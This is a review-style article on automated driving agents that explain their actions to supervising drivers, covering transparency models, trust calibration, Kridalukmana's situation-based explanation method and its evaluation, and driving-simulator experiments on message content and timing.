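# Automated driving agents that explain themselves to the human driver: methods and evidence

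## What a driver needs to know about the agent that is driving

An automated driving agent is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car for part or all of a journey. In collaborative driving, the agent controls the car while automation is on, but a person stays in the driver's seat and can overrule it. Some agents also explain their own behaviour through a spoken sentence, a line of text or a symbol on a display. These self-explanations can cover what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers add them hoping that drivers will rely on the agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

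When a car under the agent's control approaches a red light at a junction, the supervising driver, who monitors the agent and must be ready to take over, has a few seconds to brake or leave the braking to the agent. *Human-Autonomy Teaming with a Supportive Situation Awareness Model* (Kridalukmana, 2021) describes an agent designed to keep going whenever it fails to recognise the state of the light, even if the light is red. The rule gives up some safety for the convenience of other road users, since a car that stopped at every doubtful light would hold up the traffic behind it. To the driver, an agent that is about to brake late looks the same as one that has not recognised the light, so the driver needs some way to tell them apart while there is still room to stop.

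*A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving* (Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour, 2020) treats the agent as a subordinate whose goals are a subset of the driver's. The agent can control the car within limits, but it needs the driver's permission to change lanes. Each also backs up the other. The driver brakes if the agent misses a traffic light, and an agent with collision avoidance brakes if the driver is inattentive and a crash is likely.

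### Supervising and standing by

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 are relevant to collaborative driving. At Level 2, the agent handles both steering and speed, but the person must watch the road throughout. SAE International (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, the agent performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and the instruction changes to "When the feature requests, you must drive". The person may look away until that request comes. Older papers number the levels differently. Kridalukmana and colleagues place collaborative driving at "level 3" of a five-level scale from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, by which they mean automation that still needs the driver's involvement.

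The red light is a Level 2 scene. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways, where there are no traffic lights. A comparable Level 3 scene would be a motorway queue that runs into roadworks the agent cannot handle. The agent then issues a takeover request. An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) required the agent to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the person does not respond, the car may simply stop in its lane.

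These levels describe the role the design assigns to a person, not what the person actually does. ISO/SAE International point out that someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. So an explanation written for an attentive supervisor may reach someone who was reading a message.

Drivers need different explanations at Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 agent can fail without any alarm because it cannot warn the driver about a traffic light it has missed. A continuous indication of what the agent has and has not registered helps, in a form that lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. At Level 3, the agent asks the driver to take over, and the driver may know nothing about the last ten minutes of traffic. The agent then has to explain the reason for the request and the state of the road within seconds.

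The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes real-time displays of what a system is doing from explanations, given afterwards, of why it did it. It argues that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. This is expert judgement about military and operational settings and needs testing in cars, but it suggests that designers should not count on an explanation to help a driver who is two seconds from a junction.

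### Three levels of awareness and three of transparency

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts her scheme to list what an agent should show to be transparent, meaning that a person can understand and predict it. The table applies both schemes to the junction.

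| Level | What the driver has to grasp | At the red light | What the agent should show | At the red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception of the elements of the scene | The light is red, the line is close, the car is not slowing | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Red light ahead, stopping" |
| 2 | Comprehension of what they mean together | The car has to brake now | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | "Braking gently because a car is close behind" |
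| 3 | Projection into the near future | At this speed it will cross the line | Predicted outcomes, chance of success, uncertainty | "Will stop before the line; light hard to read in low sun" |

A supervising driver has to apply Endsley's levels of situation awareness to both the road and the agent. When the car approaches a red light, the driver has to see the light, notice that the car has not slowed, work out that the agent has not detected the light, and foresee that the car will drive through it.

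Unlike Endsley's levels, where a driver who has not seen the light cannot work out what it requires, Chen and colleagues' levels do not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not the reasons. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, adopt the same three levels but recommend cutting the information further, to short cues about the current state, while a task is under way and especially when time is critical. At the junction, such a cue looks sufficient, at least for detecting the error. A symbol that lights up only once the agent has recognised the red light would let the driver tell an agent that will brake late from one that has missed the light. Li, Chiossi and colleagues also caution that transparency alone does not guarantee situation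 awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the person's sense that the message is meant for them. A driver who is looking in the mirror, for example, would not see the symbol.

The early evidence for the model came from military simulations. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people scanned a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two. Adding marks for uncertainty brought no further improvement, and reported workload did not differ between displays.

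The participants could not yet use that display to correct the robot, so the result concerns understanding and does not show whether understanding leads to faster intervention. The same review describes a study of an automated target classifier by Helldin and colleagues. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classifications, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The delay is usually acceptable for an analyst at a screen but may not be for a driver at a red light.

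### Understanding an agent and trusting it

A driver's mental model is their beliefs about how the agent works and when it will fail. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which concerns the present moment. For example, if the agent keeps going at lights it cannot read, a driver who knows this will keep a foot over the brake when the sun is low. A driver who wrongly assumes that the agent always stops when in doubt won't discover the mistake during months of clear weather. Kridalukmana links a poor mental model to slower and worse reactions when the agent reaches its limits. A software update can also make an accurate model outdated overnight.

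Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the agent can do in the situation at hand. Chen and colleagues classify outcomes by whether the automation was right and how the person responded. If the agent brakes for a red light, a driver who lets it brake shows calibrated trust, and one who presses the accelerator because the braking seems pointless shows distrust. If the agent misses the light, a driver who brakes shows calibrated trust, and one who sits back expecting the car to stop shows overtrust. In a fifth outcome, the person rightly overrides the agent but makes the wrong correction, such as swerving into the next lane. They class this as error, and better calibrated trust would not have prevented it.

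A driver who understands the agent better should therefore sometimes trust it less. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect trust to increase with transparency. If the agent's display reveals that it reads lights badly at dusk, a sensible driver will trust it less at dusk. So a study that reports only that explanations raised trust has not shown that they helped. In the supply-robot experiment, trust ratings were highest when the display covered all three levels, but the ratings alone cannot show whether the robot deserved that trust.

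Counting how often people correctly accept or reject an agent's advice is a more relevant measure. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues with an agent that recommended plans. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic information raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%. In that task, information about uncertainty mainly helped people notice bad advice, which a supervising driver also needs to do.

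Trust can also grow without understanding. According to studies cited by the National Academies, explanations can encourage over-reliance even when they give the listener no meaningful new information. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) includes a fictional example that shows how this could happen, although the paper uses it to make a different point. A mother and her son ride through heavy rain in a driverless taxi. A voice assures them that the car is trained for these conditions and has never crashed, which might satisfy the son but leaves the mother doubtful. A display of the surrounding vehicles and their predicted paths then convinces her. The car in the story can handle the rain, so reassurance alone would have done no harm. If its sensors had missed a vehicle, though, only the display could have revealed the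 gap.

An explanation can be clear and plausible but still misdescribe the agent. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the agent's decision. For example, a car might stop at a junction because the car in front has stopped, while its display reads "Stopping for red light". The light is red, so the driver has no reason to doubt the display and concludes that the agent can read this light. The next evening, the light is red again but there is no car in front, and the driver waits for the car to brake, but it doesn't. Kridalukmana states that explanation software should select, from all the rules that could have led to an action, the ones that did.

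An explanation is faithful if it gives the agent's actual reason for acting, but that reason can still be wrong about the street. If the agent stops because it has mistaken a red shop sign for a traffic light, "stopping for a red light" is a faithful explanation. It is also useful, because the driver can look up and see the mistake.

### Explaining backwards and forwards

A backward explanation gives the reason for an action, such as why the car stopped. A forward explanation starts from the current data and gives what the agent will do next. Kridalukmana shows the difference with an agent that has just four rules:

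1. If the distance is under 50, it is unsafe.
2. If the distance is 50 or more, it is safe.
3. If the distance is unsafe, stop.
4. If the distance is safe, keep going.

In the example, the distance is 40, with no units given. Working forward, the program compares 40 with 50, uses rule 1 to infer that the distance is unsafe, and then uses rule 3 to infer that the car will stop. Working backward, it traces the stop to rule 3, which applied because the distance was unsafe. It then traces the unsafe distance to rule 1, which applied because the distance was under 50.

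Forward and backward explanations follow the same chain, but they help a driver at different times. A forward explanation can arrive before the car acts, while the driver can still overrule the agent. A backward explanation usually arrives afterwards and helps the driver update their mental model of the agent.

Suppose the true distance in the example is still 40, but a faulty sensor reports 60, so rules 2 and 4 keep the car going. With the message "Distance 60, keeping going", an attentive driver can notice the wrong reading in time to brake. With only "Keeping going", the driver doesn't see the reading. A backward account after the event would correctly identify the cause, which would be too late to help at that junction but could help at the next one.

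### What two can do better than one

Explanations are supposed to improve joint performance, meaning how well the driver and the agent do together. Kridalukmana gives a simple formula for it. Let H be the reliability of the human and M that of the machine, each as the share of cases handled correctly. If each checks the situation separately and one correct judgement is enough, joint reliability is

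R = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − M).

If the person merely reacts to what the system supplies, so that both have to be right, it is

R = H × M.

If a human is right 90% of the time and a machine 85%, a pair making separate checks fails only when both fail, in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases, so it succeeds in 98.5%. When both must be right, the pair succeeds in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases, which is worse than the machine alone.

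The higher figure assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that the driver is no more likely to err when the agent has erred than at any other time. If q is the probability that the driver errs when the agent has erred, the pair fails in 0.15 × q of cases. Joint reliability is 98.5%, as before, when q is 10%, but drops to 92.5% when q is 50%. A driver who simply adopts the agent's view errs whenever the agent does, so q is 100% and the pair achieves 85%, no more than the agent alone. The formula also assumes that the correct decision prevails whenever either party is right, which is not the case when a driver overrules correct braking.

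An explanation can lower q if it prompts the driver to look, as a display might by showing that the agent has not recognised a light. It can also raise q, for example when a confident sentence stops the driver from looking. Kridalukmana and colleagues name over-reliance as the primary factor in many fatal crashes in collaborative driving, which suggests that a high q is a practical concern.

### Where the explanation comes from

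A component-based explanation identifies the cause from the states of sensors, actuators and other parts, so it can report a dead camera more easily than a red light. A process-based explanation traces back the rules and functions that the program executed, as in the four-rule example. Kridalukmana's own proposal is a situation-based explanation, which draws on a model of what the agent perceives, understands and intends. With explanation on demand, the driver gets an explanation, or more detail, only after asking for it. The National Academies say the choice between continuous and on-demand information still needs research.

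## Simulation studies of how an agent can find the reason for its own action

When an automated car brakes for a red light, its program compares some numbers and sends a command to the brakes. To explain the braking to the driver, further software has to work out which of the many things going on in the car led to it, and then put that into words. Engineers have looked for the reason in the car's parts, in the program's rules and in a separate model of the situation. Kridalukmana reviews work on the first two, proposes the third, and tests it in simulation on a traffic light and an overtaking manoeuvre.

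### Reading the reason off the parts

A robot module that Le proposed in 2002 shows how component-based explanation works. As Kridalukmana describes it, the module uses an abstract causal circuit, a simplified diagram of which components send signals to which. Each component state has a plain-language tag. The component moving the robot is the symptom node, and the state sending it a signal is the active cause node. To explain an action, the module looks up the tags for these two nodes and joins them. For example, if the symptom node is tagged "turning" and the signal comes from the behaviour that frees a wedged robot, tagged "trying to get unstuck", the robot reports that it is turning because it is trying to get unstuck.

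This takes little computation, and the explanation is faithful, since the signal did come from that behaviour. But the module compares only two nodes, so it stops after one step and can't add that the robot is stuck because a chair leg is in the way. A car with the same module might report that it is braking because the speed controller sent a braking command, which a driver could have guessed.

Following the signals further back would not help much at a junction. The wiring from the camera to the computer is the same whether the light is red or green, and the difference appears only once software has interpreted the image. A designer therefore has no component to tag with "the light is red". The method can report component faults, as in Kridalukmana's example, "Camera is abnormal, recognition function will fail", which a driver approaching a light would want to know. But a working camera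 facing low sun sends normal signals, and the agent may still be unable to read the light.

### Searching back through the program

A program that obeys traffic lights must contain a test for a red light, and process-based explanation is meant to trace the car's action back to that test. Kridalukmana represents the program as a tree of decision points, each with a true branch and a false branch. Each run executes only some of the branches, and a backward explanation retraces those. This took two steps in the four-rule example of stopping at an unsafe distance. Kridalukmana's traffic-light routine has 38 decision points and 61 sub-processes, and a single run passes through 15 to 37 of these nodes.

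A program that always runs ten yes-or-no tests has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, and each further test doubles the number. Real programs have far fewer routes than this formula gives, because one answer often makes another test irrelevant, but Kridalukmana still counts at least 1,440 routes through the traffic-light routine.

Standard search methods differ in the order in which they visit the decision points. Breadth-first search visits every point one step back from the action, then every point two steps back. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next, and best-first and A* search use an estimate to try the most promising branch early. Kridalukmana objects that all of them also visit branches the program never executed, so the work grows with the size of the whole program even though only one run needs explaining.

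An agent can avoid most of the search by recording its path while the program runs. Kridalukmana credits Al-Ajlan (2015) with a working memory that does this, so that the computation needed for an explanation depends on the length of one path. The explanation still has to be worded, because a stored path is a list of comparisons such as "time to collision below 10", and someone has to decide what each combination means to a driver.

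Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) wanted agents to have explicit, meaningful representations of their own behaviour, arranged as a hierarchy of beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea behind this appears in the project description *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*: people explain their own actions by citing beliefs and goals, so an agent that chooses its actions from beliefs and goals may be able to do the same. The project targeted training games and the debugging of agent programs, not cars. Kaptein and colleagues (2017) added two algorithms for searching such a hierarchy. One finds the belief that triggered the action, and the other finds the goal directly above the action. For a car stopping at a red light, the first might yield "because the light is red" and the second "because the car has to cross the junction safely".

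Kridalukmana objects that building such a hierarchy is very subjective. Two designers could give the same program different goals, and the driver would hear different reasons for identical braking. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, is concerned that existing methods often assume an agent has a single goal or several independent ones. An overtaking car's goals are to get past, keep to the speed limit and leave room for the vehicle in front, and these constantly interfere with one another.

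Reynolds (2019) avoided the subjective step with a provenance graph, which the software builds at runtime by linking each piece of data to the logic that used it. According to Kridalukmana, Reynolds conceded that sub-processes and sub-functions can make explanations hard to produce this way, and the traffic-light routine has 61 sub-processes. When engineers change the algorithms, someone has to redraw the logic hierarchy.

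All of this concerns agents that follow written rules. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) worked with an agent that plans by weighing probabilities of hidden states, and used sentence templates to turn the contents of its planning model into English. Fukuchi and colleagues (2017) worked with an agent that learned by trial and error, and reused the wording of the instructions that people had given it. Kridalukmana does not cover either kind of agent, so we can conclude little from the results below about cars driven by a trained neural network.

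### A model of the situation beside the program

*Self-Explaining Abilities of an Intelligent Agent for Transparency* (2022), a journal article, presents Kridalukmana's situation-based alternative. The method leaves the program unchanged and adds a small model of the agent's own situation awareness alongside it.

In a car-following example, the program contains the line "if there is a lead vehicle and the time to collision is below 10, run the car-following function". The function adjusts the car's acceleration to hold the time to collision at 10. The model replaces all of this with three linked nodes: "lead vehicle", "tailing situation" and "manoeuvre based on the lead vehicle". When the program reports a lead vehicle, the first node becomes true, and then so do the other two. A driver can understand these nodes without seeing the function's arithmetic.

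The full method has five steps.

1. Software converts sensor readings and program variables into a few discrete states. It first assigns each reading a degree of membership in a fuzzy set, a category with gradual edges, and then applies a cut-off, written α. Suppose that membership in "close" is 1 at a time to collision of 5 seconds, falls steadily to 0 at 15 seconds, and that α is 0.5. A reading of 8 seconds has membership (15 − 8)/10 = 0.7 and counts as close, while a reading of 12 seconds has 0.3 and does not.

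2. These states enter a Bayesian network, a diagram of nodes in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it, its parents. Root nodes stand for perception, intermediate nodes for understanding and leaf nodes for the action the designer intended in that situation. The probability of any complete set of states is the product, over all nodes, of P(node | its parents).

3. An observer copies the states of the important nodes into an episodic memory, which holds them for a short window of time. It drops states that another state already implies. A node with the states "success", "failure" and "not available" loses "failure", for instance. If two of the remaining states tie for the highest probability, weights that the designer has chosen in advance decide between them.

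4. The software compares the stored states with a library of known situations. The similarity between the current situation and a library entry is

 r = (1/m) × (number of node states that agree),

 where m is the number of states compared. A perfect match scores 1.

5. The library entry with the highest score supplies the sentence for the driver.

The mathematics is simpler than it looks. In the first step's example, the fuzzy set and the cut-off together amount to the rule "close means under 10 seconds", so the set's gradual edge does not affect the result. The Bayesian network also makes little use of probabilities. Kridalukmana advises designers to fill its tables with only zeros and ones, so that two actions can never both look possible, and says that the network is meant to represent causes, not to reason under uncertainty. With such tables, and with the program setting every root node,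 the network works as a logic circuit.

The thesis matches situations by Manhattan distance and the 2022 paper by Hamming distance, but this difference matters little. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between two lists of numbers, and Hamming distance counts the places where two lists differ. The two distances are equal if every entry is 0 or 1.

Most of the work is in designing the networks. Kridalukmana recommends two states per node and never more than three, a separate network for each task, and plain words for the intermediate nodes. The nodes just before an action should each stand for one distinct situation, so that the software rarely has to look further back. Someone who knows the program well has to make all these choices, so the method still has the subjectivity that Kridalukmana finds in belief and goal hierarchies.

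### The light that the agent cannot read

In the traffic-light case, the agent keeps going at a light it can't recognise. Kridalukmana expects a supervising driver to assume that the agent has seen green until the car runs the red light. The driver lacks information at each level of situation awareness and can't see how well the agent recognises the light, how it has understood the situation or whether its response will be appropriate. The proposed remedies are a traffic-light icon, a statement of the situation as the agent understands it, and a display of the action, with or without a request to take over.

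The network for this case has 22 nodes. Seven are root nodes: whether the car is approaching a light, whether it has entered the nearer of two road segments ahead, whether there is a lead vehicle, whether that vehicle is on the near side of the light, and whether the light is red, green or unknown. Three leaf nodes stand for actions (keep going, adjust to the lead vehicle, stop), and a fourth estimates whether the agent will manage to obey the light.

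Kridalukmana ran three scenarios, all with the car in the nearer segment.

| Light, as the agent perceives it | Lead vehicle | Action | Gist of the sentence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | Keep going | Will probably fail to obey the light, which it has not recognised; no vehicle ahead to follow |
| Unknown | Present | Adjust to the lead vehicle | May succeed although it has not recognised the light |
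| Green | None | Keep going | Will pass successfully; green light detected |

The first and third scenarios feel identical to the driver, but they differ at two nodes in the network, "light unknown, nearer segment" and "light green, nearer segment". A third node, which represents a green or unknown light with a lead vehicle present, is false in both scenarios.

Readers can check the matching step by hand. In the first scenario, the stored states of the three nodes (lead vehicle with green or unknown light, green light, unknown light) are false, false and true. The library entry for an unrecognised light lists false, "not available" and true, while the entry for a green light lists false, true and "not available". Even if "not available" counts as a mismatch, the unrecognised-light entry matches two of the three states and the green-light entry matches only one, so the driver gets the correct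 sentence.

The software examines four nodes to get from the action "keep going" to the sentence that explains it. The intermediate nodes already contain the agent's interpretation of the light, so the software does not need to examine the perceptions beneath them.

The estimate of success is less convincing. The table gives the agent a 99% chance of obeying the light if it has recognised the light, 70% if it has not but can follow a lead vehicle, and 1% if it can do neither. Kridalukmana entered these figures by hand rather than deriving them from driving records. The 1% can't be the right probability, because an unrecognised light is sometimes green. If a light is green 40% of the time, a car that keeps going will be correct in about 40% of cases. A driver who sees a green light but keeps reading that the car will probably fail will soon stop taking the message seriously.

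The 99% figure has the opposite fault, because it covers every light the agent thinks it has recognised. If the agent mistakes a red light for green, the network receives "green" and the driver reads that the car will pass successfully. The method works much better when the agent knows it can't read a light than when it misreads one. An attentive driver could still catch the error by comparing the message with the road, but the optimistic forecast gives them less reason to look.

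The designer's choice of nodes also limits what the agent can tell the driver. The network has nodes for red, green and unknown but none for yellow, which Kridalukmana groups with green and unknown because the agent responds to all three in the same way. The agent therefore cannot report that it has noticed the light turn yellow, which a driver would probably want to know.

### A cancelled overtaking manoeuvre

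In the overtaking case, the agent first suggests the manoeuvre, and the driver agrees by using the turn signal. Partway through, something changes and the agent abandons the manoeuvre. If the car is still behind the vehicle it meant to pass, it returns to its old lane. If it is already alongside or in front, it stays in the overtaking lane. The driver now sees the car carrying out a different plan from the one they approved, and may well wonder why it is not moving back.

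The network needs 39 nodes for this. Three kinds of event can make the agent cancel overtaking: the vehicle being overtaken speeds up, so that passing it would break the speed limit; the vehicle ahead in the overtaking lane slows down; or there is no longer enough room to move back in. The explanation combines the event with the car's position. In the first scenario, the driver learns that the car is in the middle of passing and has cancelled because the other vehicle sped up and overtaking it would now mean exceeding the speed limit.

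Kridalukmana's second scenario has two causes at once. The car has just passed another vehicle when the one ahead slows down, which also leaves no room to move back in. Each library entry that Kridalukmana prints for this action has one true node and five false ones. When the stored states include two true nodes, the entries for the slower vehicle and the missing space each match five of the six states, so choosing the most similar entry doesn't break the tie. The explanation in the thesis names both causes, as a driver would want, so either the full library must have a combined entry or the software must join two entries. Designers must plan in advance for every pair of causes that can occur together.

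In the third scenario, the agent's explanation does not match the script. In the script, the car has just moved into the overtaking lane when the vehicle ahead in that lane slows down, but the agent explains that the *overtaken* vehicle sped up. Both events lead the car to return to its original lane. The mismatch is most likely a mistake in writing up the scenario, but if the agent did produce that sentence in the scripted situation, the explanation was false. The evaluation would not have revealed this, because it counts how many nodes the software visits, and the count is three either way.

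The printed table for the node "overtaken vehicle increases its speed" contains a similar error. It makes the node false when the predicted overtaking speed is over the limit and true otherwise, which is the wrong way round. This is probably another misprint, since the method gives the correct result for the first scenario. But the method depends on dozens of small tables that someone fills in by hand, and one reversed row can make the system give the driver a fluent account of something that did not happen.

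### What the evaluation counted

Kridalukmana compared the situation-based method with a process-based one on both cases.

| | Traffic light, process-based | Traffic light, situation-based | Overtaking, process-based | Overtaking, situation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the model | 99 | 22 | 105 | 39 |
| Depth | 15–37 | 3–4 | 11–60 | 3–7 |
| Possible paths, or links between nodes | 1,440 paths | 32 links | 993 paths | 64 links |
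| Nodes revisited in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | 17, 33, 18 | 4, 3, 3 | 45, 47, 59 | 6, 6, 3 |

Summed over the three scenarios, the search for the reason visits 10 nodes instead of 68 at the traffic light (85% fewer) and 15 instead of 151 when overtaking (90% fewer). The larger counts are for a process-based search that revisits only the decision points that the program executed, as it would with a working memory. They also leave out further decision points inside the sub-processes, so the comparison does not exaggerate the new method's advantage.

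The 1,440 paths and 32 links in the third row of the table, however, are not directly comparable. A path is a complete route through the program, while a link joins two nodes, and a few links can form many paths.

The last row also leaves out the work of updating the network. Kridalukmana acknowledges that the network has to update all its links whenever it receives new input, whether or not anyone wants an explanation. If updating a node counts the same as visiting one, the new method takes 25 or 26 steps in the traffic-light case (22 updates plus three or four visits). The process-based search takes 17, 33 and 18, so it would need fewer steps in two of the three scenarios. In the overtaking case, the new method would take 45, 45 and 42 steps against 45, 47 and 59, which is a tie in the first scenario and fewer steps in the other two. This comparison is rough, since an update and a visit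 may not take equally long, but it does show that the large reductions apply to the search for a reason and not to the whole job of producing an explanation.

The situation-based method may help more by reducing the number of explanations people have to write than by saving computing time. A car's computer should easily be able to retrace 59 decision points. With a process-based method, Kridalukmana points out, the designer might in the worst case have to supply a reason for each of 1,440 paths, although many could share one. For the situation-based library, Kridalukmana prints eight entries for the traffic light and ten for overtaking. The reduction in writing is a strong practical argument for the situation-based method, however one counts visits.

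The abstract of *Self-Explaining Abilities of an Intelligent Agent for Transparency* goes further than the thesis. It describes tests of the same two situations in CARLA, a driving simulator, and claims that the method "potentially reduces the search space", computes better and brings a lower "cognitive workload". It gives no figures for these claims, mentions no drivers and does not identify whose workload would be lower.

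The thesis offers no human measurements to support the workload claim. Its evaluation covers only nodes, depths and paths, with no drivers or timings. Kridalukmana acknowledges that the evaluation is less about whether the information improves human situation awareness than about how efficiently the agent generates it. A workload figure computed from a graph's complexity would describe the software, or perhaps the person who maintains it. People report workload on questionnaires or reveal it by doing worse at a second task, and without such a result the claim is not evidence that the explanations make supervising easier.

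The other check was a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much knowing the state of one node reduces the uncertainty about another. Kridalukmana used it to see which perceptions most affect which actions. For example, being near a light with a lead vehicle on the near side of it strongly favours adjusting to that vehicle, but the designer had already written that relationship into the tables. The analysis can catch mistakes in how the network was set up, but it can't show that the car behaves as the network predicts.

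### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

Kridalukmana states that the situation model does not affect the agent's behaviour. The program drives the car, and the network runs in parallel to describe what the program does. The designed action in the network should be the same as the action the program takes, but nothing in the method enforces this, so the explanation is correct only when the two actions match.

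Suppose a software update introduces a fault that makes the car keep going at a red light when there is no vehicle ahead. The agent still recognises the light, so the network receives "red" and "no lead vehicle" and sets its "stop" node to true. This starts the search for a reason, which retrieves a sentence saying that the light is red and the car is preparing to stop. The search doesn't check whether the car is braking, so the driver gets this reassuring message even though the car isn't stopping and only the driver could prevent a crash.

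Kridalukmana counts the network's independence from the program as an advantage, and found that the network still represented the situations reliably after changes to some of the stopping logic. This helps designers who have to maintain explanations through frequent updates, but a driver would not learn from the explanations that the car now stops differently. A process-based explanation breaks when the program changes, which is inconvenient but alerts someone to the change.

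The objection applies more to some parts of the sentence than to others. The root nodes take their values from the program's own variables. If the network holds "light unknown", the recognition software returned "unknown", and that part of the sentence is as faithful as that variable. But the step from the situation to the action is the designer's claim about the program. In the case that motivated the method, the useful part of the sentence is that the agent has not recognised the light. This comes straight from the program, and a driver could act on it even if the rest of the sentence were wrong.

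Kridalukmana lists keeping the network synchronised with the program as a potential problem. At 50 km/h, a network that lags by half a second would describe the road as it was when the car was about 7 metres further back.

An engineer could guard against the worst failure by comparing the network's action with the command sent to the car. If the action is "stop" but the command is to keep the car's speed, the agent could withhold the explanation and show the driver the disagreement. Kridalukmana does not include such a check. The check would not prove that the stated reason is right, because two causes can lead to the same action, as in the third overtaking scenario. Testing the reason would require changing one cause at a time in the simulator and seeing whether the car's action and the explanation change together.

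Using separate networks for separate tasks again raises Montese's concern about competing goals. If an agent gives up overtaking because there is a traffic light ahead, its reason spans both networks, and neither can express it. *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024) instead represents the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, as a single directed graph with descriptions in natural language. A policy graph is also only a description of the agent, so someone would have to check in the same way that it matches the car's behaviour. Other researchers use concept-based explanations for neural planners.

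### What to show when time is short

A correct reason doesn't help a driver who has no time to read it. Kridalukmana criticises the three-level model of agent transparency for ignoring how long a situation lasts, and proposes a time-constraint-driven transparency model for deciding what the agent should display.

The model sorts information into 11 themes. Four are mandatory: what the agent will do next, the state of the objects that matter to the task, the task itself and the reason for the decision. The other seven appear only where they are relevant, and include the likelihood of failure, requests for consent and changes of route. Each situation has a time constraint. It is strong if the situation lasts only briefly, for example under 15 seconds, low if it lasts more than about five minutes, and medium in between. Each theme in turn has a visibility index from 0 to 2. Themes with index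 2 appear in every situation, those with index 1 only when the constraint is medium or low, and those with index 0 only when it is low. (One table in the thesis pairs a strong constraint with index 0, which contradicts both the text and the accompanying diagram.)

Kridalukmana demonstrates the displays in CARLA with a car approaching a traffic light. The farther road segment counts as medium, and there the driver sees all four mandatory themes plus the likelihood of failure. The nearer segment counts as strong, and there the display should keep to essentials. Kridalukmana calls the reason the core of transparency but admits that a driver will struggle to use it in a short-lived situation, and suggests replacing text with simple cues such as icons where possible.

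Kridalukmana stipulated these thresholds, and they suit junctions poorly. At 50 km/h a car travels about 208 metres in 15 seconds, so under this rule the agent would have to show and remove the fuller display while the light was still more than 200 metres away. If the agent only discovers at 80 metres that it can't read the light, the driver has under six seconds and gets the short version, which may reduce the causes the agent traced to one symbol for an unrecognised light.

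The model handles hardware failures worse. It classes them as miscellaneous information, which is not among the themes available even under a medium constraint, so they would appear only when the driver has minutes to spare. If a camera failed on the way to a junction, the driver would still learn that the agent had not recognised the traffic light, but not that the same camera may also be missing the car in front, which is the one message the old component-based method could have delivered.

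## Driving-simulator experiments on what the car says and when

Kridalukmana's agent could trace why it kept going at a traffic light it couldn't read, but the evaluation included no drivers. Other researchers have put people in simulated cars and varied the message's wording, its timing, and how much of the agent's perception appears on a display. Participants clearly liked some messages more than others, but there is much less evidence that any message made them drive or supervise better. The best-known result comes from 64 students.

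### What a simulator can measure

In a simulator, researchers can send the same pedestrian into the road at the same moment in every drive and change only what the car says. They can also stage near-collisions without endangering anyone. The equipment varies widely. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) used half a Ford Mustang facing three projection screens, while *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) used a complete Nissan Versa. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a steering wheel, pedals, monitors and eye-tracking glasses. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) used a virtual-reality headset and a passenger seat.

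| Experiment | People | Their role | Length | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 students aged 18–27 | Drove a car that braked by itself in emergencies | About 30 minutes | Content of a spoken message |
| Du and colleagues | 32, mean age 27 | Sat at the wheel but did not drive | Four drives of 6–8 minutes | Timing of the message; a request for approval |
| Li and colleagues | 29, mean age 26 | Watched the car drive and could brake | Three drives of under 3 minutes | Amount of visual information |
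| Hamid and colleagues | 41, aged 19–30 | Rode as passengers, sometimes using a phone | About an hour, with questionnaires | Whether the car spoke at once, later or not at all |

Only the first and third experiments let people use the pedals, as a supervising driver can. The cars in the other two were at SAE Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set conditions.

All four studies relied heavily on questionnaires. Participants rate statements or adjectives on a scale, often from 1 to 7, and the standard NASA-TLX form asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. Eye trackers record fixations (the eye resting on one spot), saccades (jumps between spots) and pupil width, which tends to grow with mental effort. Pedal presses show when someone intervenes.

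Du and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of physical danger in a simulator may have affected how anxious their participants felt. Simulator drives are also short and unusually eventful. These participants met something unexpected every minute or two, whereas a commuter might go weeks without such an event while hearing the same voice explain routine stops. A half-hour session can't show whether a driver still listens to the voice after six months.

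### The car's action or its reason

In the experiment by Koo and colleagues, participants drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker appeared. Three of the four groups heard a voice message, with about a second between the message and the braking. One group of 16 heard only the action, "Car is braking", another heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The fourth group heard no message.

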